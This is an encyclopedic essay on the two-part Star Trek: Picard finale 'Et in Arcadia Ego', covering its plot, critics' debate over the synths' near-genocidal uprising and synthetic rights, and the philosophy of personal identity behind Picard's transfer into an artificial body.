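# "Et in Arcadia Ego": the synth uprising and Picard's mind transfer in Star Trek: Picard

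## What happens in "Et in Arcadia Ego"?

"Et in Arcadia Ego" is the two-part finale of the first season of *Star Trek: Picard*, an American science-fiction series on the streaming service CBS All Access. Part 1, the ninth of ten episodes, came out on 19 March 2020, according to CBS's episode list, and Part 2 followed on 26 March. Akiva Goldsman directed both. Michael Chabon, a novelist and the season's showrunner, wrote the script of Part 1 with Ayelet Waldman, from a story by the two of them and Goldsman. He wrote the script of Part 2 alone and shared the story credit with Goldsman, according to the credits in Trek Report's *PICARD*. Patrick Stewart plays Jean-Luc Picard. Isa Briones plays Soji and Sutra, two artificial women with the same face, and Brent Spiner plays the android Data and a human scientist, Altan Soong.

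The Latin title means "Even in Arcadia, there am I". Arcadia is an idyllic countryside, and the speaker is Death. In Nicolas Poussin's 1637–38 painting of the same title, shepherds in such a landscape gather round a tomb inscribed with those words. The finale's Arcadia is the planet Coppelius, which shares its name with the frightening figure in "The Sandman", E. T. A. Hoffmann's German story about a young man who falls in love with an automaton.

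### Picard, Data and the ban on synths

Picard first appeared as captain of the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which began in 1987. He serves in Starfleet, the exploration and defence service of the United Federation of Planets, a union of worlds that includes Earth. One of his officers, Data, is an android, an artificial person that the later series calls a synth.

In the 1989 episode "The Measure of a Man", a scientist, Bruce Maddox, wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more like him. Data refuses, and a hearing has to settle whether he may. Picard defends him, and Picard's first officer, William Riker, has to prosecute despite not believing the case. *Star Trek*, DeCandido's (2011) rewatch of the old series, describes how Riker has Data bend steel with his bare hands, removes Data's forearm and finally switches him off. Picard responds by asking Data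 about the belongings he packed when he expected to leave the ship, which point to memory and sentiment. He then calls Maddox, who defines sentience as intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness, and Picard shows that Data has the first two. Since Maddox hopes to build many more androids, Picard asks the court whether it will condemn Data and all who come after him to slavery. The judge, Captain Louvois, leaves open whether Data has a soul but rules that he has the freedom to choose, and Data declines the procedure.

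Data dies saving Picard's life in the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002). Before his death, he copies his memories into B4, another android of the same family. The season takes place in 2399, twenty years after Data's death, when Picard has retired to his family's vineyard and dreams about his friend.

Fourteen years before the season opens, Starfleet was preparing a fleet to evacuate the Romulans, old rivals of the Federation, from the path of a supernova. Synth workers on Mars then destroyed the shipyards and the rescue fleet. The Federation banned synthetic life, Starfleet gave up the rescue, and Picard resigned in protest. Riker and his wife, Deanna Troi, lost their son Thad because the ban also outlawed the medical procedure he needed.

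Picard and his companions don't learn until the eighth episode that the Zhat Vash, a secret Romulan order devoted to preventing advanced synthetic life, staged the attack. The order had planted the half-Romulan Commodore Oh in Starfleet, where she rose to head of security. The Zhat Vash act on the Admonition, an ancient recorded message that they interpret as a warning against synths.

Maddox, meanwhile, had gone into hiding and kept building. He made twin daughters, Dahj and Soji, from a single neuron that held Data's memories. Their bodies were close to human, and they didn't know they were artificial. Romulan assassins kill Dahj in the first episode, and Picard, who has a terminal brain illness, sets out to find Soji before the assassins do. He travels on a small ship, La Sirena, with its pilot, Chris Rios; Raffi Musiker, once his first officer; Elnor, a young Romulan swordsman whom he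 had befriended as a boy; and Agnes Jurati, a roboticist who used to be Maddox's lover. Jurati is secretly under the influence of a vision of the Admonition that Oh forced into her mind, and it leads her to murder Maddox halfway through the season. Narek, a Romulan spy, courts Soji, uses her dreams to trace where she was born and then tries to kill her. She escapes with Picard, remembers the way home and sets a course for it.

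### Part 1: the colony on Coppelius

La Sirena travels 25 light years to Coppelius in 15 minutes through a tunnel in space built by the Borg, part-machine beings who absorb other peoples into a collective mind. Narek follows the ship out of the tunnel and opens fire. A derelict Borg vessel, the Artifact, arrives next, carrying Elnor and Seven of Nine, a former Borg. Giant orchids then rise from the planet, close around all three ships and drag them to the ground.

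Picard loses consciousness on the way down. Jurati scans him and finds the illness, so Picard tells the others that he is dying and makes clear he does not want to discuss it. They walk to the wreck of the Artifact, where Raffi uses its repaired scanners to count 218 approaching Romulan warships. Elnor stays there with Seven to protect the freed Borg, while the rest go on to the settlement.

They find a sunny compound full of synths, most of them in pairs of twins, some with Data's gold skin. One of them, Arcana, recognises Picard and asks to touch his wrinkles. The only human resident is Altan Soong, whose father created Data. Soong ran the colony with Maddox. Soji warns the colony about the fleet. The synths can grow more orchids, but not in time, and they have no ship. They lost their only one along with two synths, Jana and Beautiful Flower, whom Rios's former captain killed on Starfleet's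 orders.

Jana's twin, Sutra, suspects that the Admonition drives organic people mad because its makers meant it for synthetic minds. She has taught herself the mind meld, a Vulcan telepathic technique, and with Jurati's consent she uses it to see the vision that Oh left behind. According to Metawitches' *Star Trek* (2020) recap of Part 1, Sutra finds the offer of help she had hoped for. An alliance of synthetic beings somewhere beyond known space will come when synths call, and will destroy organic life to protect them. Sutra wants to build a beacon to call them. Soji objects to killing all organic life and would rather put everyone aboard La Sirena and leave. They are still arguing when other synths bring in Narek, injured, as a prisoner.

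Rios and Raffi go back to repair the ship with a tool from the synths that works by imagination. In his laboratory, Soong shows Jurati the golem, a blank artificial body he is making for himself as he grows old. It has no way to receive a mind, which was the part of the work Maddox handled. Soong tells Jurati that she must make up for Maddox's death and could do so by giving a life, and she agrees to help.

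Arcana's twin, Saga, is guarding Narek. He tries to charm her and then Soji, telling Soji that he loves her and that the Romulans will burn the planet. Soji calls him sad and twisted and walks out. She asks Picard whether killing can be right if it is the only way to survive, and it takes him some time to realise that the question is practical. While they talk, Sutra relieves Saga at the cell, lowers the barrier and asks Narek whether he wants to be free. After a scream, Soji finds that Narek has gone and that Saga is dead in Soong's arms, with her own glass hummingbird through her eye.

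Sutra gathers the colony. She tells the synths that organics have now taken another sister from them and will always hunt them, that the Romulans are a day away, and that the Admonition contains the frequencies for the call. Picard speaks against her. He offers to take the synths to safety on his ship and plead their case to the Federation, which he is sure will listen to him. Soong laughs and reminds everyone that the Federation did not listen to Picard after Mars. With Soji's agreement, the synths lock Picard in Maddox's old room, and she tells him that her people cannot be his means of redemption. He has already spent part of the day there, reporting first contact with the colony to Starfleet and asking Starfleet to protect it, but nobody has replied. Jurati says she sides with the synths and stays free.

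### Part 2: the beacon and the fleet

Soji visits Picard in his room and tells him that organics have made every life-and-death choice for synths until now. She sees no alternative to the beacon. Picard answers, "To say you have no choice, is a failure of imagination," and begs her not to become the monster the Romulans fear.

Narek reaches the Artifact, where his sister Narissa, a Zhat Vash commander, is hiding. He takes a bag of grenades from there to La Sirena, which Rios has just repaired, and proposes an alliance against the beacon. Elnor, who has followed him, would rather kill him. That evening by a campfire, Narek tells them the Romulan legend of Ganmadan, in which two demon sisters open the sky at the end of time and let in worse demons. The Zhat Vash believe the second sister, the Destroyer, is Soji. When Raffi asks whether the story is a prophecy, Narek says he considers it history.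 The next day they enter the settlement, pretending Narek is their prisoner and hiding a grenade inside Rios's football.

Jurati was only pretending to have changed sides. She gets Soong out of the laboratory, removes the remaining eye from Saga's body and holds it up to the scanner on Picard's door. She and Picard slip away to La Sirena. Jurati worries about synths whose technology is generations ahead of anything humans have, and Picard tells her that they are also children, taught only by a couple of hermits and the fear of extermination. He takes off, intending to teach them by example.

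Back in the laboratory, Soong has been recovering Saga's memories as a keepsake for Arcana, and in them he sees how she died. Accounts of the killing vary. Narek boasts to his sister that he has killed a synth. The official site's *Recap* (2020) of Part 2 calls Sutra the murderer and leaves Narek out, and Krishna had already guessed it was Sutra in *Recap*, the same site's summary of Part 1. Trek Report names both. Metawitches' *Star Trek* (2020) recap of Part 2 gives the fullest description, in which Narek holds Saga by the shoulders while Sutra drives the hummingbird into her eye. Some of the confusion probably comes from the dialogue, because Soong then accuses Sutra of having *helped* Narek kill her sister, which makes Narek the killer. Soong understands that she wanted a shock to win the others over to the beacon. He knocks her out with a hand-held device and joins the saboteurs.

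Their attack fails. Other synths pin Narek down while he shouts at Soji to stop. Rios launches the football, but Soji catches it and hurls it into the sky, where it explodes. Around the same time, on the Artifact, Narissa aims the ship's weapons at La Sirena. Seven fights her hand to hand and throws her down a shaft to avenge Hugh, the leader of the freed Borg, whom Narissa had killed.

Detailed recaps agree on the order of what comes next, though short summaries often scramble it. The Romulan fleet arrives under Oh, who orders her crews to sterilise the planet. The colony launches its orchids, and the Romulans shoot their way through them. Picard calls Soji and tells her he is giving her his life, hoping this will change her mind. Jurati uses the synths' repair tool to fill space with hundreds of false La Sirenas, and the Romulans fire on them, hitting the real ship as well. Soji sees it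 spin away, cries out, pauses and then finishes her work. The beacon lights and a ring opens in the sky.

Starfleet arrives only after that, just as Oh is about to fire on the settlement. Riker has come out of retirement to command the fleet. He announces that the Federation has placed the planet under its protection in response to the message Picard sent from Maddox's room, and he gives Oh one chance to stand down. She readies her weapons instead, and Riker does the same.

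Picard, now in great pain, has Jurati inject him with a drug that will keep him going but hasten his death. He speaks to Soji on a channel that both fleets can hear. Soji points out that the Federation he is vouching for banned her kind. He replies that its ships could have joined the Romulans but have not, because they trust her to choose well, and that he saved her people so that they could save his. In Women at Warp's *Picard Recap* of Part 2, metal tentacles are already reaching through the opening when Soji makes up her mind and smashes the controls. The ring closes, Oh backs down, and Riker cheerfully says goodbye and escorts the Romulans away.

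### Picard's death and waking

Picard collapses as soon as Riker has gone. Soji beams him down to the planet, where his crew gather round him, and he tells her that she always had the choice not to be the Destroyer. He dies in Raffi's arms. Rios and Seven get drunk together at sunset, and Elnor weeps on Raffi's shoulder.

Then Picard opens his eyes in a room much like his study, with Data sitting across from him. Data explains that they are inside a computer simulation, which Soong built around the memories Data had copied into B4. Data made that copy before his death, so he doesn't remember dying. Picard, who cannot forget it, admits that he has always wished he had died in Data's place. Data asks whether Picard regrets giving his life for Soji and her people. Picard says he doesn't regret it for an instant, and Data asks why he himself should feel any differently about his sacrifice. Picard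 finally tells Data that he loved him.

Picard also learns that he will not stay in the simulation, because Soong and Jurati, with help from Soji, copied his brain before it stopped working. Data asks him to switch off the simulation after he leaves, because Data wants to live, however briefly, knowing that his life will end. Picard promises, walks through a door into white light and wakes in the golem.

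Picard asks, "Am I real?", and Soji tells him that of course he is. His new body looks like his old one at 94 and has no special powers. Its makers left out the brain defect and gave it roughly the lifespan he could have expected without the illness, though Picard says he would not have minded another ten or twenty years. He then keeps his promise to Data by pulling the memory blocks from the machine. As he does so, Data lies on a couch in the simulation listening to "Blue Skies", grows old and dies, with a younger Picard holding his hand.

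In the last scene, Soji mentions that the Federation has lifted the ban on synths and that she is free to travel. She leaves Coppelius on La Sirena with Picard, Rios, Raffi, Jurati, Elnor and Seven. Narek does not appear after the synths drag him off, and Sutra is last seen lying unconscious where Soong left her.

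## Does the uprising support or undermine the case for synthetic rights?

For most of the season, the synths are victims. The Federation has outlawed them, Romulan assassins hunt them, and the colony on Coppelius mostly wants to stay hidden. Then, within about a day, the colony sets out to have every organic being in the galaxy killed. How much this weakens its claim to freedom depends on how good its reasons were, and most of them come from the Admonition.

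### The Admonition's argument

Damien Williams, discussing the series on the blog A Future Worth Thinking About, gives the words of the message in full. After a line about a "dance of division and replication", the machine alliance makes five claims:

1. Organic life evolves and longs for perfection, and this longing leads it to create synthetic life.
2. Organics come to see that perfection as a threat once they realise that their creations do not age, fall ill or die.
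3. They will then try to destroy their creations, and will destroy themselves in the attempt.
4. An alliance of synthetic beings stands outside time and space, watching, and will come if synths call.
5. The alliance will protect the synths, and organic life will become extinct.

The first three claims are a forecast and the last two are an offer, but none is an instruction to strike first. Sutra adds that instruction herself when she tells the colony that organics will always hunt them. To justify it, she has to go beyond the alliance's message and assume that all organic societies behave this way, that synths have no milder means of protecting themselves, and that their survival outweighs the lives of everyone else, including people who have never heard of them.

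The second claim is weak even within *Star Trek*, which also has artificial people who aren't androids. Holograms are figures of projected light and force fields, and some are self-aware. The classicist Amy Norgard (2024), in *Artificial Life, Divinity, and Mythology in Star Trek*, describes the Doctor, the holographic physician of *Star Trek: Voyager*, as immune to illness and impossible to injure unless something compromises his program. Yet holograms stayed legal when the Federation banned synths, as the critic Abigail Nussbaum points out in Wrong Questions' *One More Adventure*. If organics couldn't bear agelessness, the ban should have covered holograms too. The destruction of Mars's shipyards frightened the Federation, not the synths' agelessness. The claim fits the synths poorly too. Dahj, Jana and Saga all die by violence, and the golem's makers give it an ordinary human lifespan,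 so agelessness seems to be up to the designer.

A later Metawitches analysis of the season compares the alliance's view of organics to how people treat large predators or livestock. Synths who adopt that view condemn all organics for what some have done, just as the ban condemned all synths for the actions of some.

### How the Zhat Vash bring the war about

The Zhat Vash created much of the evidence for the forecast. Their attack on Mars got them the ban they wanted, but the ban drove Maddox into hiding, and the synths he built there grew up with good reason to fear the outside world. Commodore Oh ordered the deaths of the colony's envoys, Beautiful Flower and Sutra's twin, Jana. The vision that Oh forced on Jurati then gave Sutra the frequencies for the call. Without the Zhat Vash, the colony would have had much less motive to build the beacon and, as far as the season shows, no way to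 do so.

Norgard compares this kind of conflict to the succession myths in Hesiod's *Theogony*, a Greek poem about the origins of the gods. Ouranos, the sky, hates his children and won't let them out of their mother's womb, and his son Kronos castrates and overthrows him. Remembering this, Kronos swallows his own children, but Zeus defeats him and locks him in the underworld. Zeus in turn fears the children of Metis, so he swallows her while she is pregnant with Athena. Norgard also finds fear passed down through generations on both sides of the finale's conflict. Zhat Vash families hand on their secret and their hatred, while the alliance passes its experience of hostile organics to young synths who had no part in it. Zeus's precaution works, and the Zhat Vash are betting that theirs will too.

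The Romulan Zhat Vash caused the attack on Mars, but the Federation exploited the synth workers without their help. Castro and Sethness Castro, in *Bibliophilia & Anarchism in Star Trek*, describe the workers as exploited labourers who rebel against their enslavement by the Federation. This gets the cause of the attack wrong, but Norgard also calls the workers slaves. She recalls that Guinan, the Enterprise's bartender, warned Picard of this outcome in "The Measure of a Man", describing whole generations of "disposable people". After the attack, the Federation dismantled all its active synths and halted all research.

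Nussbaum thinks making Oh the culprit shifts the blame from the Federation to an outside agitator. She also wonders why nobody in the Federation considered the more plausible explanation, that someone had hacked the workers.

This is why Williams calls the Admonition half right. He says humans have always told themselves a story in which they create new life, become afraid of it, try to destroy it and perhaps learn better. But he rejects the conclusion that synths must therefore kill all humans, which he calls a self-fulfilling version of the Oedipus myth, told from Oedipus's side. In the myth, a king hears that his son will kill him and has the baby abandoned, which ensures that they later meet as strangers and fight.

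### Whether Soji had a choice

Soji herself raises the best objection to the beacon while the colony is still undecided. Talking to Picard about Jurati's murder of Maddox, she says that she is trying to understand "the logic of sacrifice". Picard dislikes the phrase and tells her that it depends on whether you are the person holding the knife, in an exchange that David Atwell quotes in Reel World Theology's *Et In Arcadia Ego, Part 1* (2020). Soji suggests that all rationales for killing may come from fear, which she calls the opposite of logic. She then asks what happens if killing is the only way to survive, and by Part 2 she believes that it is.

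She should have kept the word, because the colony had at least four options. Her first idea was to flee. She and Picard seem to assume that La Sirena could carry everyone, and Rios needed only seconds to repair it with the synths' tool. Leaving would have meant a life on the run. Metawitches argues that the synths could have borne this and waited it out, since there had never been many of them and the ban had never applied everywhere.

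Picard also offered to argue the synths' case before the Federation. He could guarantee nothing, as the official site's *Recap* of Part 2 says in Soji's defence, and she barely knew him. The Federation had already ignored him once, so a sensible synth might have thought his chances quite low. But if he had failed, the synths would have been refugees, just as they would have been under the first option.

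Fighting looked hopeless, with a handful of orchids against 218 warships. Still, the colony had options it didn't use. Jurati used that same tool to create false ships, which drew the fleet's fire for a few moments, and no synth had thought of doing this. A battle would also have been ordinary self-defence. In her Daily Dot recap of Part 2, Gavia Baker-Whitelaw is otherwise hard on the plot but says she can certainly understand Soji wanting to strike back at the Romulans.

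The beacon was the only option that promised certain rescue, and the promise came from strangers the synths knew only through a recording. Using it would have killed Soong, Picard and Kestra, the daughter of Riker and Troi, whom Soji had befriended three episodes earlier. Baker-Whitelaw complains that neither Soji nor Picard ever fully admits the scale of this. They discuss whether Soji will become what the Romulans fear rather than the billions of people who would die.

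Soji is right that organics have made the life-and-death choices for synths until now. Maddox didn't even tell her what she was. But that doesn't mean she has only one option now. Self-defence justifies killing the people who are attacking you, but not everyone else in the galaxy, least of all when someone is offering you a way out. Nussbaum finds Picard's offer "so obviously preferable to galactic genocide" that she thinks the idea of a dilemma is obscene. *Recap* is gentler, saying that Soji probably doesn't want to wipe out organic life, but if she believes that only one side can survive, she picks her own. That makes her easier to understand, but the belief was false and she had the means to see that.

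The other synths hardly chose the uprising. Sutra won them over with a death she had helped to arrange. Castro and Sethness Castro compare her to Sergei Nechaev, the Russian revolutionary who in 1869 murdered a student in his own circle for questioning his methods. According to Metawitches, when she later promises the colony that its liberators are coming, the others stand and listen in silence, unmoved. Baker-Whitelaw notes that they take no part in the moral debate. She thinks this weakens the season's case for them, since characters without personalities or meaningful dialogue don't come across as "just as human" as the organics. Their passivity also makes it hard to blame them as a people, because most of them neither argued for the beacon nor knew how Sutra had got their consent.

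### Picard's answer

Picard tells Jurati on La Sirena that the synths are children raised by fear, and his answer to the beacon starts from that view. In Trek Report's account, he adds that "fear is an incompetent teacher". He says the synths have life but nobody is teaching them what it is for, and that being alive is a responsibility as well as a right. He has to teach them that by example in under seven minutes.

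Picard had made a similar argument long before. Williams recalls "Emergence", a 1994 episode of *The Next Generation* in which the Enterprise's systems give rise to a new intelligence. Data tells Picard that he took a substantial risk by letting it complete its task. Picard replies that the intelligence grew out of the crew's records, logs and fantasies, so if their experiences were honourable, they could trust it. On that view, when an artificial mind behaves badly, we should look first at the people who formed it.

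Events on Coppelius support this fairly well. Metawitches can't tell whether Soong knocks Sutra out with an off switch or something like a stun gun, but argues that the synths haven't learned to respect others because Soong doesn't respect their control over their own bodies. Even Jurati, who is trying to save everyone, takes Saga's eye with only a brief apology.

The explanation fits Soji less well. Baker-Whitelaw finds the decision believable for synths who have never left the planet, but Soji lived as a human among other people for three years. Nussbaum adds that Soji never seems young on screen, although she is only three years old. Calling the synths children also creates a problem, because adults make decisions for children, and Soji resents exactly that. Picard mostly avoids this problem by leaving the decision to her. Even when a Starfleet armada arrives that could presumably have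 destroyed the beacon, he uses his remaining strength to talk to Soji.

### Danger and desert

Nussbaum criticizes the finale for having Soji and the other androids agree to the beacon. She writes that this choice should put them beyond reasonable pity and proves them unworthy to live, just as the bigots have argued all season. She might have accepted it if the writers had done more to show Soji's grief, rage or youth. Baker-Whitelaw says the synths prove the Zhat Vash right, because they are an existential threat. She compares Soji and Sutra to Magneto, the militant leader in the *X-Men* comics, and Data to Professor X, who wants mutants to live peacefully among humans.

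The Zhat Vash are right about the danger. But they believed that advanced synths would turn on organic life whatever anyone did, and the finale shows only that frightened synths may do so when someone is coming to exterminate them.

A people also does not lose its right to live because some of its members attempt something monstrous. In the same hour, Oh orders her fleet to sterilise an inhabited planet, yet nobody concludes that Romulans deserve extinction, and Riker escorts the fleet home. In "The Measure of a Man", Captain Louvois gave Data the freedom to choose without asking whether every later android would be harmless. The uprising on Coppelius does damage the more sentimental argument that synths deserve rights because they are gentle, like Data.

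It also leaves a practical problem, which Nussbaum raises in her last footnote. Any synth can access the message, send the signal and end all organic life, and at least one community was willing to. The Federation lifts the ban anyway, and the closing scenes contain no plan to prevent a second signal. She considers the situation untenable. The Zhat Vash's remedy would make it worse, though, because being hunted gave the colony a reason to send the signal. Treating synths well is probably the best precaution available, but a single resentful synth could still send it.

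### What changes Soji's mind

Nussbaum also denies that Soji changes morally. Picard offers his life to show her that organics deserve trust, but in Nussbaum's account Riker's fleet decides the outcome. The writers have repaired the Federation offscreen, so it has no moral arc either.

The order of events partly supports her view. Soji finishes the beacon even after she sees La Sirena hit, so the sacrifice alone doesn't stop her. Riker's arrival alone doesn't stop her either, since she closes the ring only after Picard has answered her objection to the Federation. DeCandido (2023), in *All Good Things…*, a review of the series finale, credits Picard's speech with stopping Soji. Baker-Whitelaw, despite her complaints, writes that his words "do eventually break through". Norgard also writes that Picard persuades the synths to trust humans, and sees this as a way out of the cycle of fear that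 runs through Hesiod.

Picard argues that Starfleet could have joined the Romulans and hasn't, an argument he could not have made an hour earlier, before the fleet arrived. It answers the third claim of the Admonition, that organics will try to destroy the synths they create, because these organics are prepared to go to war for synths. Soji has been treating a forecast about all organics as certain, and one clear exception is enough to refute it. Nussbaum wanted her to turn back out of moral consideration. She seems to turn back partly because she has better evidence, which is less stirring but still to her credit. The fleet is there because Picard asked Starfleet to protect the colony, so the kind of appeal that Soong had laughed at worked.

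### Faces, holograms and labour

Rebecca Rosen argues in the health-humanities journal *Synapsis* that Soji recoils partly because of Picard's emotional appeals, but also because she doesn't recognise herself in the faceless, snakelike machines coming through the ring. Rosen calls the sight "the opposite of a mirror". No dialogue reported in the recaps confirms this reading, but the machines' tentacles do appear just before Soji smashes the controls.

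Rosen argues more broadly that the season keeps tying personhood to anatomy. B4 lies in pieces in a drawer. Soji recovers a memory of her own body as an unassembled doll. Criminals trade in the implants of former Borg, and Rosen thinks the respectable scientists are more like these criminals than they would like, since both groups see bodies as collections of parts. Soji and her siblings escape being seen this way because they are flesh and blood and look human. If Rosen is right, the season makes a good case for the rights of synths who resemble their makers but offers little support for the rights of other synths.

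Williams objects to the ending for much the same reason. The heroes accept these particular synths as some of the good ones, which he calls an old and gentle form of bigotry, and the story leaves the Admonition's logic as a whole unchallenged. He judges this by the franchise's motto, "Infinite Diversity in Infinite Combinations". He argues that *Star Trek* has always welcomed machine minds most readily when they were trying to be human, as Data was. Voyager's Doctor, who wanted people to accept him as himself, had a harder time. As Norgard recounts, a legal arbiter let him control a novel he had written but would not rule that he was a person, and older holograms with his face were working in mines.

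So Williams can't see why the season barely addresses holograms, or why the machine alliance takes no interest in them. He thinks that if the writers wanted a revolt, holograms should have been the greater threat. They already had the Doctor's subversive novel and the example of Moriarty, a holographic character from *The Next Generation*, to inspire them.

In a reply to a reader below her essay, Nussbaum points out that Rios crews his ship with holograms and nobody wonders whether they would choose the work. She says the season reduces the issue to whether synthetics are good or evil, when it should have addressed whether anyone may enslave intelligent beings because they were made for a task. Despite their mistake about Mars, Castro and Sethness Castro come closer to her question because they begin with how the workers were treated. They have no sympathy for the beacon, which they see as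 a group threatened with extermination threatening everyone else with the same. They take it as a warning about how trauma reproduces abuse and how rebellions go bad. One can accept all of that and still think the workers on Mars had a just complaint, which they never get to voice in the season.

### What became of the machine alliance

*Recap* ends its account of Part 2 by asking whether the machines will still seek out the synths, now that they know the synths exist. It says the thing in the ring looks a lot like Control, the murderous artificial intelligence of *Star Trek: Discovery*, though the alliance is probably too old to be Control. Williams considers whether Control sent the Admonition as a trick, but doesn't think that would fix the story, because Control's motives made little sense either.

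The two later seasons seem not to have returned to any of this. Before the second season, Metawitches wondered whether the writers would drop the alliance as if it had never happened. Castro and Sethness Castro's summary of that season mentions a fascist version of Earth, a Borg Queen and a journey back to Los Angeles, but not the alliance. When the series ended in 2023, DeCandido listed the people and storylines that the last episode left out, including a new branch of the Borg from the previous season. He mentions the "Cthulhu AI" only in passing, as something Picard once talked Soji out of letting in.

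## Is the Picard who wakes up the same person?

When Picard wakes in the golem and asks whether he is real, Soji says "of course." By the standard the season applies to her, the man who wakes is a person, but her answer leaves open whether he is Jean-Luc Picard.

### How the transfer works

Picard has Irumodic Syndrome, a brain disease that first appeared in the last episode of *The Next Generation*, "All Good Things…", according to Gizmodo's *Picard's a Synth Now*. By the middle of Part 2, the golem is ready to receive a mind and Soong has shown Jurati the computer that holds Maddox's research on transferring one, so both the body and the method exist when Picard collapses.

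The procedure happens offscreen, and Data describes it afterwards. While Picard's brain was still working, Soong, Jurati and Soji scanned it, mapped it and transferred a complete "neural image". They must have finished just in time, because Picard remembers something in his head giving way "like a child's sand castle collapsing".

Picard first goes to the simulation where Data lives. Data insists that the room is simulated but Picard is not. The director, Akiva Goldsman, told Liz Shannon Miller of Paste (2020) that the place is largely extrapolated from both characters' neural patterns, as if by an algorithm meant to make them comfortable. Its door even sounds like the doors on the old Enterprise. If Picard can argue, grieve and make a promise there, then his mind is already running without a brain, and the golem only gives it a body.

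The golem is closer to a cultured human body than to a machine. Michael Chabon told fans on Instagram that it was "organically cultured and grown", according to TrekToday's *Chabon Answers Fan Questions About Star Trek*. Soong gave it no extra strength because he doubted that a man would want to adjust to a new body after 94 years in the old one. An algorithm that controls its cells gives it an ordinary human lifespan, though Chabon called the length a guess and said it could vary.

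### Why the makers did it

The writers planned Picard's death early and discussed about 25 ways to end the season. In *How Star Trek: Picard Pulled Off Game-Changing Finale Scene* (2020), a Hollywood Reporter interview, Chabon recalls the meeting at which he, Goldsman and the writer Kirsten Beyer pitched the idea to executive producer Alex Kurtzman. Chabon said that if Picard was going to stand up for the season's claim that synths have a right to exist, "he needs to prove it with his life."

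Goldsman brought Picard back as a synth to test the audience. He asked Paste's readers whether they felt differently about him now.

The test is lenient because Picard keeps the face, voice and manners that viewers had known for over thirty years. It also assumes that he is still Picard. A viewer who thinks Picard died, and that somebody else now has his memories, might well feel differently about this new person without being prejudiced against synths.

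The show's makers wanted viewers to believe that Picard died. Chabon said that when Picard asks whether he is dead and Data says yes, "that's the truth". In the same interview, he said that Picard has a new body and a new brain structure but the same mind and consciousness. Chabon and Kurtzman have both called Picard after the transfer "the same person", according to Inverse's *Picard Season 2 will answer a huge question from the finale*. These statements are consistent if Picard's body died but the person survived, which assumes a particular theory of what a person is.

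### Why Data stays behind

Fans quickly asked why Data couldn't have a golem too. Chabon replied that Soong and Maddox never meant the golem for Data, that a transfer would have been impossible, and that Data wouldn't have wanted one. ComicBook.com's *Why Didn't Data Get a New Body Like Picard?* (2020) quotes him describing the simulated Data as a sophisticated reconstruction, "not a fully accurate, literal transcription". Soong had rebuilt Data from memories that Maddox recovered from a single neuron, whereas Picard's image was a complete copy taken from his living brain.

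That explains why a Data in a golem might not be quite the original Data. It doesn't explain why the transfer would fail, since an imperfect copy of a mind should be as easy to transfer as an exact one. The production reasons for not bringing Data back are easier to follow. Chabon recalled, in remarks collected by TrekCore (2020), that Brent Spiner had asked the writers not to "un-kill" Data. Spiner also thought he was getting too old to play an android who doesn't age.

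Data asks Picard to switch him off because he wants a life that can end. When Picard asks whether he wants to die, Data answers, "Not exactly, sir." He says a butterfly that lived forever would not really be a butterfly, and he thinks peace, love and friendship are precious only when they cannot last.

This is a weak argument for ending Data's life that day. A mortal body like Picard's new one would have given him what he says he wants, along with some years to enjoy it. But if Chabon is right that Data could not leave the simulation, his only alternative was to stay there indefinitely. Metawitches reckons that he may already have been there for 14 years, perhaps dormant for most of them. His wish to die is easy to understand under those conditions.

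### What would make him Picard?

Philosophers call this the persistence question: what makes some past or future being *you*? It is about whether there is one individual or two, not whether someone's character has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Identity* sets out the main answers.

The most popular account of personal identity since the early twentieth century has been psychological continuity. A later being is psychologically connected with you if its mental states depend in large part on yours, through the right kind of cause. It is psychologically continuous with you if a chain of such connections links the two of you, so you can be the same person as a child whose life you have forgotten. The golem's memories, his love for Data and his sense of duty all come from the dying man's brain, so he seems to be Picard on this view. But philosophers disagree about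 which causes are the right kind. Sydney Shoemaker thought that a person could survive by having the whole state of their brain copied into another, while Peter Unger, who also held a psychological view, disagreed.

The rival view is that you go wherever your body or living organism goes. On this view, the golem isn't Picard, even though it has organic tissue, because it is a different organism that was lying in Soong's laboratory while Picard was still walking around outside. The view also implies that if surgeons put your brain into another head, you would stay behind with an empty skull, which many people find very hard to accept.

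A third group of philosophers denies that any such test exists. They hold that memories and bodies are evidence of who someone is but never guarantee it.

Picard already had artificial parts. Ryan Britt, writing for SYFY Wire (2020), points to his artificial heart and to the implants he received when the Borg absorbed him and renamed him Locutus. But surgeons put that heart into a living man, who carried on living. Inverse's comparison of the golem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced over the years, fails for the same reason. The people on Coppelius built a new body and copied Picard's mind into it instead of replacing his parts one at a time.

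### Two Picards

Suppose Soong and Jurati do everything as before, except that a treatment saves the old brain after the scan. The golem wakes and asks whether he is real, while the old man whose brain was scanned lies alive in the next bed. Both remember commanding the Enterprise, and both expect to go home to the same vineyard.

The simplest psychological view implies that each of them is Picard, which is impossible because they are two people and Picard is one. Defenders of the view have two main responses. Many add a rule against branching, so that a later being is Picard only if nobody else is psychologically continuous with him at the same time. Others, including David Lewis, hold that there were two people from the start, who shared one body until the scan separated them.

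| View | Old brain dies, as in the episode | Old brain recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Same body or organism | Picard is dead and the golem is someone new | The man in the next bed is Picard |
| Psychological continuity, but copying doesn't count | Picard is dead and the golem is someone new | The man in the next bed is Picard |
| Psychological continuity, copying counts, no branching | The golem is Picard | Neither is Picard |
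| Two people sharing a body | The golem is Picard | Each is one of two people who had both been called Picard |

The third row has the strangest results. In the second case, Picard no longer exists, even though the old man only had a scan and lost nothing. In the first, the golem is Picard only because somebody else died. Derek Parfit concluded that we should care about whether someone in the future continues our mental life, and that whether that person is strictly *us* doesn't matter in itself. By that standard, the golem gives Picard nearly everything he could want.

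The golem can't tell from his memories whether he is the same person, because a perfect copy would also remember dying and be just as sure of having woken up.

None of this arises in the episode, because the old brain fails straight after the scan and there is only one golem. We never see Picard look at his own corpse, although Inverse reports that Chabon found the idea "interesting". Metawitches noticed that the problem could also arise through a twin. Maddox's method made artificial brains in pairs, and almost every synth on Coppelius has a twin, but we never see one for Picard. A twin with the same memories would also have had a claim to be Picard, even with the old body dead.

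Two Picards would also have ruined the story. If the original Picard had recovered, he would not have given his life for Soji. If he had stayed dead while two golems woke, his friends would not have known which one to welcome back. Chabon and Kurtzman's view that he is the "same person" is reasonable, and a version of the most popular theory supports it. But it depends on accepting copying as survival, and the episode contains no argument for that.

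### The page on Memory Alpha

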